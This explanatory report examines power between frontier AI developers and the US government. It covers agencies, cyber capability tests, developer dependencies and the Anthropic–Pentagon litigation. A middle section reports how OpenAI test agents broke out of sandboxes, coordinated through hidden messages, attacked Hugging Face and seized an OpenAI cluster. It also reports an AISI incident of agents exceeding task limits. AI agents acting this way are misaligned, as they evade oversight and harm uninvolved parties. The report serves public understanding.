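# How a balance of power between frontier AI developers and the state could be designed and kept predictable

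## What does a balance of power between an AI developer and a state mean?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The leading American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train a model by processing huge amounts of text, code and images on thousands of specialised chips until it can write, reason and operate other software. The same model can draft a letter, find a flaw in a bank's computer system or help military staff sort intelligence. Governments therefore want to buy frontier models and fear what other people may do with them, but private companies build them.

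Frontier AI relies far more on private money than earlier strategic technologies did. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, that public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The first figure leaves out military research and the second covers more than research, but the gap of about thirty to one would remain large even after a substantial correction. Part of the reason for the gap is that nuclear weapons and moon rockets had no ready market outside the state, whereas language models found paying users at once. Those users, along with investors, pay for the next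 round of chips, electricity and researchers. Expertise is also concentrated in AI companies, so officials who want to know what a new model can do usually have to ask the company that made it.

### The American public bodies

On the government's side there is no single actor. In the United States at least six kinds of public body hold some power over frontier developers:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out; NIST is the standards institute within the Commerce Department that houses it.
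- The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency within the Department of War, has a director who decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export bureau, controls the sale abroad of advanced chips and other sensitive technology.
- The Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, buys AI for the armed forces and can shut a supplier out of military work.
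- Congress writes the statutes, controls the budget and can summon both officials and executives.
- The states pass AI laws of their own, which their attorneys general enforce.

CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It got its present name after a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), so the change doesn't imply a finding about the models.

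Authority has moved along with the labels. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where staff complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department (carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). More movement is likely. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies handle AI, and to question developers as well.

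### Balance, dominance, command and merger

A balance of power between an AI developer and a state is an arrangement in which each can check the other and neither can simply dictate. The state can restrict the developer on grounds that the law recognises, and the developer can refuse a demand, object in public or sue, and stay in business. The phrase comes from diplomacy, where it describes states none of which can overpower the others. Between a developer and a state it cannot mean equality, because the state makes the law under which the company exists and can fine or dissolve it, while the company has no police or voters.

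Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, by political, economic or technical means. They argue that states and firms can strengthen as well as weaken each other, contrary to the common view that one side gains whatever the other loses. States strengthen firms with subsidies and priority access to chips, for instance, and firms strengthen states with military software and economic growth that brings in tax revenue. Governments weaken firms through antitrust suits and export controls, while companies weaken states by threatening to relocate or keeping the details of their models secret. A state and a company can do several of these things at once. Segal notes that Anthropic's model Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled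 the company a supply chain risk.

A balance differs from three other arrangements.

A firm dominates a state when the government cannot carry out an essential task without the firm's consent and has no lawful way to overrule it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer gives a wartime example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. In 2022 Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites, but Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone strike, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Any supplier may decline work, so a single refusal amounts to dominance only when the government has no other supplier and no legal power to compel the one that refused.

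Under command, the company carries out the state's plan. Segal's example is China, where the interests of technology firms and the government sometimes differ, but the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it.

In a merger, owners and officials come to want the same things, so neither has much reason to check the other. Bremmer fears this outcome most for the United States, describing a "fusion of state and tech power" in which public institutions serve the goals of a small technology elite. A merger can look like a healthy partnership to those inside it while it harms outsiders such as rival firms and ordinary citizens. Cooperation alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a balance from a merger. A better sign of balance is that either party has recently refused the other something important without suffering serious harm.

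### Bremmer's sovereignty and Segal's missing balance

Bremmer's worry about fusion revises a bolder claim he made in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. He argued that a handful of technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space because they built it, own it and write its rules. His summary, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, supports the claim with cases in which companies acted and governments did not. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. When Russian hackers broke into US government agencies, Microsoft found them before the NSA did. Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, later extended the thesis to AI developers in *The AI power paradox*.

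The evidence from these episodes supports the view that developers have control without final authority, which falls short of sovereignty. A developer can often act first, but the state can overrule it afterwards if it has a legal tool for doing so. A sovereign has the last say, whereas Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 on receipt of a government export order. Bremmer himself concedes that the companies' servers, money and people all sit in territories under national law. His original essay, as quoted by The Week in *Is Big Tech its own country?*, also grants that the companies "face constraints on their power to act" and answer to shareholders, employees and users. Singh and Reuel cite another critic, who doubts that technology firms will replace states but thinks their wealth may let them capture or ignore political power.

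Segal argues that American policymakers need to secure a "productive and predictable" balance of power between AI firms and the state, and that no such balance exists. As evidence, he cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which he sees an apparent attempt to punish one company and intimidate the rest. If Washington oversteps or politicises the relationship, he expects innovation at home to slow and foreign partners to stop trusting American technology.

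One dispute is weak evidence for such a general claim, and it can be read another way. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, went to court and stayed in business, while the Pentagon took its military work elsewhere. Each side did check the other, but neither could foresee how far the other would go, so Segal's second adjective fits the case better than his noun does.

Segal does not define "predictable", and his comparison with China shows why a definition matters. He counts China's stable relationship with its firms among its competitive advantages, but the stability he describes comes from the state's command over them. A company can know exactly what officials expect of it and still be unable to refuse. An arrangement can therefore be predictable without being balanced, and the reverse is also possible.

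### Five tests of predictability

In *The Morality of Law*, first published in 1964, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller used the story of an inept king called Rex to describe eight ways to fail to make law. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explains that each failure points to a feature that law must have. Cases should be decided by general rules that are public, clear, consistent and stable enough to follow. The rules should apply only to future conduct and demand only what is possible, and officials should enforce them as announced.

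A related principle, legal certainty, requires that the law let those subject to it regulate their own conduct. The economist Friedrich Hayek put the point in terms of planning, asking for rules that let people "foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Rule of Law*, 2016). A company about to spend a year and a great deal of money on a new model has a practical need for such rules.

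Fuller's conditions concern enacted general rules, so they cannot be applied unchanged to AI developers. He accepted that some tasks of government call for other forms, including what he termed managerial direction. Much of the state's power over developers is of this kind, such as a purchase, a security review or an urgent order to one company. Five tests adapt his conditions, together with legal certainty, to such powers.

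1. There is a trigger known beforehand. The developer can find out which event, finding or level of capability brings the power into play. Most of Fuller's list meets here, since nobody can know a trigger that is secret, vague, retroactive or constantly changing.
2. There is a named decision-maker. Fuller has no such condition, but two of his imply it. Agencies with overlapping powers can issue contradictory orders, and nobody can compare official conduct with the rule without knowing whose conduct to look at.
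3. There is a deadline. Legal certainty supplies this test more than Fuller does. An open-ended review blocks planning as effectively as a secret rule, and it lets an official hold a decision back until the company gives way on something else.
4. The decision-maker states reasons. Without them a developer cannot tell whether the official applied the announced rule or another one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among the procedural demands of the rule of law, a right to reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments.
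5. There is independent review with a remedy. The same list begins with a hearing before an impartial and independent tribunal. The remedy matters because a favourable ruling is worth little to a company whose customers left while it waited.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is a first example of how the tests apply. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most cyber-capable models before release. It names the Director of the NSA as the decision-maker and caps the government's early access at 30 days. But the benchmarking behind the threshold is classified, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The framework does well on the second and third tests and badly on the others.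 Its defenders can reply that a voluntary scheme involves no coercion and needs no such safeguards, which is a fair answer only as long as developers can really decline.

A more general objection to fixing triggers in advance is that AI changes too quickly. Bremmer argues that regulation as a whole has this problem, because rules written for today's models would be out of date by the time governments applied them. Some scholars of administrative law have also long rejected the idea that official discretion is arbitrary by nature. The five tests allow an official wide discretion over what to do, so long as the company knows when that discretion begins, who holds it, how long it lasts and who can correct a mistake. Publishing a threshold still has a drawback, because it also shows a careless developer how close to the limit it can go.

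A power can pass all five tests and still be foolish or far too strong. If a statute banned every model above a stated level of capability and closed any company that trained one, developers would think it ruinous, but they would know exactly what it prohibited. An official who has approved every release so far, but follows no written standard and could refuse the next one without explanation, is lenient but unpredictable. Companies have every reason to stay in his favour. Fuller described his conditions as neutral towards the aims of law in a section of his book, although he also thought that rulers hesitate to write cruelty into statutes. His critics pointed to apartheid in South Africa and slavery in the American South, where well-drafted law served gross injustice.

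Governments also want developers to be predictable. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Tsiporah Fried traces the Pentagon's position to the fear that a supplier might suspend its service in a crisis based on its own interpretation of a contract. Because the five tests apply to public powers, a developer's power to withhold its product needs separate limits, which have to come mainly from the contract.

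### Timeline, 2025–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Department of Commerce |
| July 2025 | Anthropic gains authorisation to deploy Claude on classified US government networks | Fried |
| 27 February 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; the Department of War declares the company a supply chain risk | Fried |
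| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government issues an export order on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fried |
| October 2026 | President Trump puts Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy | CNA |
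| November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress | WilmerHale |

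## In what ways do frontier developers rival the state, and where do they still depend on it?

Bremmer's claim that technology companies hold a form of sovereignty conflates several kinds of power. A frontier developer has at least four: the capabilities of its models, knowledge that officials lack, control over who may use the models, and money and computing power. It can be ahead of most governments in one and weak in another.

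### Cyber operations

Intelligence agencies have long specialised in breaking into computer networks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now measures how well AI models do it. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

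By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead was short. But both ranges were easy targets. They had no human defenders, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that such models could attack small, weakly defended networks.

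OpenAI made a larger claim about its own model that summer. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed the model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

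- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself, which is a reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records that sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's capabilities.

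The best outside evidence on Astra came three months later, in December, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

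AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC's deputy technology chief noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

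None of these tests compares a model with a state's own hackers. AISI measures models against the time human experts need for a task, but a state's cyber operation also needs intelligence about the target, a way to stay hidden and a political purpose. The NCSC still expects states to be the main attackers. Its annual report, summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. The claim that frontier developers rival the state is well supported for finding and exploiting technical flaws, but it remains a forecast for running a whole campaign against a defended target.

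### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

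The incident began on 8 July with a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents, copies of its models that each work through a task alone, to solve problems from the ExploitGym benchmark. In each problem, the model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some may have no solution. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without general internet access. To see what the models could do, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products.

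Agents that were stuck exploited a weakness in an internal service that supplied their software packages. This let them reach the internet and leave one another messages in directory names. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

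Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Others stayed out, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many had already worked out the hidden answers, but they wrongly assumed in their reasoning that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked.

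Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and taken control of a research cluster. The company linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, one of several warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on.

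The outside investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their work gives independent support to the account of what the agents did. It did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of how OpenAI missed the agents' actions rests mainly on the company's own report.

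The incident shows why a state-like capability need not mean state-like power. If a developer attacks somebody on purpose, the threat of prosecution and the loss of customers can deter its executives. If outsiders steal the model, or trick a released version into helping them, the defence is security and counter-espionage. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's own systems acted without authorisation. Nobody at the company chose the target, so the law had no decision to deter, and only containment and monitoring could have prevented the attack.

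Singh and Reuel define power as influence over what another does, which fits deliberate use best. OpenAI gained no influence over Hugging Face in the incident, and it lost control of part of its own network. A government facing a similar incident would be dealing more with a dangerous accident than with a rival, though the damage could be just as great.

The test would still have been dangerous if the state had run it. AISI also had an incident, in which agents it was testing went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

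### Knowledge that officials lack

Developers can also learn things through their models before any government does. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there.

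The companies reported their discoveries to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies said publicly that AI companies had made such discoveries, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. A regulator that examined only released models could not have known that unreleased ones could make these discoveries.

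AISI's results show that a public body can produce its own findings. British and American government testers have also jointly examined a Chinese model, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Keeping such findings current is harder because they can go out of date without a new product launch. The jump in Mythos Preview's results between April and May, for example, came from a later version of the same model.

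The tests also become outdated quickly. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also struggles to measure how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could not measure the limit of their abilities.

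Developers can find out what their AI systems are doing before the state can, because they have the models, the logs and the staff to study them. This advantage is limited, because developers don't always know what their systems are doing either. OpenAI's leaders, for example, didn't know what their own agents were doing in July.

### Control over access

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Epoch AI puts the cost of the accompanying defence programme at more than $100 million. OpenAI released Astra widely in September but at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. In both cases a private company decided who could use the strongest available tool to find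 weaknesses in their own systems. Governments usually make such decisions about dangerous technology. The Cairo Review argues that a developer which restricts a model in this way has conceded the main premise behind state control.

Segal warns that companies could go further and cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. This is still a forecast, and he gives no example of a developer doing it. A company could more plausibly do this to a small country with no developer of its own than to the United States, whose government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

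Competition also limits any one developer's control over who can use advanced AI. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match its systems' ability to find and exploit weaknesses. Once anyone can download such a model, its maker can no longer choose who uses it. Cloud companies also have some control. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and The Cairo Review suggests, based on this, that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

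### Money and computing power

The ratio of about thirty to one between private AI investment and public AI research spending in the United States is only a rough guide, because it compares calendar year 2024 with a fiscal year that began that October. The private figure also covers the whole American AI sector, and most companies in it don't train frontier models.

In February 2026, OpenAI researchers quoted by Segal thought it plausible that private spending on developing and scaling advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country, the United States presumably being an exception. The spending on scaling includes buying and running chips, whereas a military research budget excludes most of what armed forces cost, such as soldiers' pay and finished weapons. Even if the claim is right, it shows only that the AI industry as a whole can pay for research on a military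 scale, not that any one developer could pay for an army.

Market values can also mislead because a company cannot spend its valuation as a treasury spends tax revenue. In December, a headline that LBC carried alongside *UK public transport network 'at risk'* put Anthropic's value at more than £1.5 trillion after its stock market flotation. That sum is what investors think the company's future profits are worth. The US government has a budget of several trillion dollars a year and could put far more into AI research if Congress chose to, so its small share reflects a political choice more than a lack of money.

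In computing power, American developers rival most other states more clearly than they rival their own. Computing power is concentrated by country as well as by company. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal. These figures include privately owned machines, so the US government doesn't control all that computing power day to day, but the data centres are on American soil and subject to American law. European governments have no such power over the companies they rely on.

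### What developers need from states

According to the Cairo Review, developers need official support for things including chips, power, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets. They also depend on the state for lawful force, courts, visas and counter-espionage.

| Need | What the state provides | Could a developer manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful force | Police, armed forces and legal authority for cyber operations | No |
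| Courts | Enforcement of contracts and protection against unlawful orders | No |
| Chips | Trade and export rules that decide where chips may go | Only within those rules |
| Electricity | Approval of power stations and grid connections | Partly, by building its own supply, which also needs approval |
| Permits | Permission to build data centres | No, but it can look for a more willing place |
| Visas | Entry for foreign researchers | Partly, by hiring locally or opening offices abroad |
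| Protection against spies | Intelligence warnings, investigations and prosecutions | Partly, by guarding its own systems |
| Customers | Government contracts and trade agreements | Often, if private demand is strong |

Frontier developers most clearly fall short of the state in their legal authority to use force. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos in June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, probably for later offensive operations. If Anthropic used it to break into those networks on its own initiative, its staff could face prosecution. The December cryptography warning showed a similar limit. The two developers found the weaknesses and can replace the encryption on their own systems, which they plan to do by mid-2027, but they cannot set the security rules for military networks.

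Developers also depend on governments to help them recruit staff and protect secrets. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, by Segal's figures, while the United States attracts the most talented. American developers therefore need immigration officials to admit some of those researchers, and counter-intelligence officers to watch for the few who might be working for a foreign state. Spying is a risk for suppliers too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in December Congress questioned the head of Nvidia, the chip designer, about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy that could have helped more powerful chips reach Beijing.

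Government business is easier to replace. Anthropic went public at a very high valuation in the same year that the Department of War declared it a supply chain risk. Investors evidently believed that private customers could sustain the company, or that the dispute would end. Losing a military contract may hurt a smaller developer much more.

Courts complicate the idea that developers depend on "the state", because courts are part of the state and developers rely on them for protection against its other branches. A company can therefore win a lawsuit against the American government while depending completely on American law.

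Officials can't always turn a developer's needs into a usable threat, and they have more leverage over a single developer than over the industry as a whole. Refusing power connections to every frontier developer would slow the American industry and help its Chinese competitors, so a government that wants to stay ahead can hardly make that threat credible. Withholding a contract or an export licence from one company harms the government's interests much less, particularly when a competitor can supply a similar model.

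Segal suggests that even these dependencies might not hold if developers build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. He thinks they could then design new weapons and use them to seize power. Many leaders of frontier developers expect present methods to keep working, which could bring such a system within three to five years, but he notes that other researchers are more sceptical. Until then, frontier models run on chips in large, power-hungry buildings that the police can enter with a warrant.

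## Who decides how the military may use a private model?

A developer that sells a frontier model to the armed forces can limit its use by setting a usage policy, which is a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts by contract, and by training the model to refuse certain requests. In 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic disputed both kinds of limit, and two courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

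### The contract and the demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, from March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

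The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department insisted on a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", which would remove Anthropic's own limits and leave only those in the law. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

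Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This is an engineering judgement that could change as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that legislators did not consider when they wrote existing law. A promise to use Claude only lawfully does not address this concern, because the concern is that the law has a gap. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

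On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

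President Trump announced his decision on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, and Hegseth followed a little over an hour later. Their posts contained three measures of very different breadth:

- Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase it out.
- No company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
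- The Department of War would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from certain military purchases.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

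Other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had already begun to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes with one important difference

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and the relevant section is 41 U.S.C. 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit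 Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the two laws' definitions of risk, and Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains the special route to court under FASCSA.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | The Secretary of War | Executive agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
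| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings the official must make | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, by a 2–1 ruling |
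| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, in Anthropic's case | The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days of notice |

Section 3252 covers sensitive systems such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It gives the secretary no power over other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, make written findings and tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Department regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

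The section also lets the government withhold its reasons from the supplier, and a clause then appears to bar review by any federal court. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that clause, and Judge Rita Lin in California heard the case. Anthropic had to file two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under each statute go to a different court.

### The first rulings

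Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked all three measures while the case went on. The department could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency suspension of the order.

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the separate FASCSA designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during the US war with Iran, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports, and they sped up the case. After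 the ruling, Anthropic was still subject to the FASCSA designation but free of the other one.

### The August judgment for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that the government had broken the law in three main ways.

The government had retaliated against protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post, and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for about two years, and no one had recorded a supply chain concern. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

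The government had also denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts or access a model once the department has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department tests it first. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

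Finally, Hegseth had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth did not discuss gentler measures in his letters to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

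Lin rejected one of Anthropic's larger claims, that the president's order violated the separation of powers. She also repeated that the department may choose its own AI vendor.

### The September decision for the government

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the statutory sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, the supplier's motive is irrelevant. Katsas did not dispute that section 3252 requires hostile intent or that Anthropic had none.

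Katsas then asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one agency, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. Given these incidents, the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", in Katsas's words, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

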